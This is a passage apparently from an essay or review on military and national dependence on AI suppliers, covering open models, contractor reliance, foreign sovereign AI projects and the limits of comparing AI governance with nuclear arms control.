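Switching to an open model would solve only part of the Pentagon's problem. The developer would have no access to the deployed model, but that was already true of Anthropic and the Claude models it had delivered. A permissive licence would remove the disputed contract terms, but training would still affect how the model behaves. The Pentagon would also need someone to make the next version. Grogan thought in March that open models had already reached the frontier, but the July tests showed that they clearly lagged on cyber tasks.

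He is more convincing about how dependence spreads. Defence contractors build systems on an AI model, so a change in the model or its terms of use can affect every system that relies on it. The military may therefore depend on a company it has no direct contract with. A second supplier helps only if contractors can switch without rebuilding their products.

Foreign governments depend on American suppliers even more, and they have less power over them. Worry about relying on GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou. AI is harder to duplicate because a frontier model soon falls behind, while a satellite system can serve for years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Many of these projects will therefore replace dependence on an American model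 with dependence on American chips or data centres.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

The works Hatz reviews repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes much faster than institutions do. Outsiders find it hard to verify what a model can do or whether a developer is keeping an agreement. No event has produced a shared view of AI's dangers the way Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Developers can also publish a finished model for anyone to copy, which has no equivalent in nuclear technology.

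Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because some of its uses do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Ideas such as deterrence help people describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. The history makes bold proposals easier to take seriously, since in 1946 the United States formally proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Governments can also learn from past failures what not to try.

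The argument is weakest when a case is used as a warning, because a warning depends on similarity as much as a policy template does. Some historians think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. That is a useful warning for AI negotiators only if China would see an American proposal the same way. This seems plausible, but the evidence has to come from present-day China.

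The nuclear age is also a single case. The American monopoly on civil nuclear power, the Cold War and the fear that followed Hiroshima all began within a few years of one another, so nobody can measure what the monopoly would have achieved without the other two.
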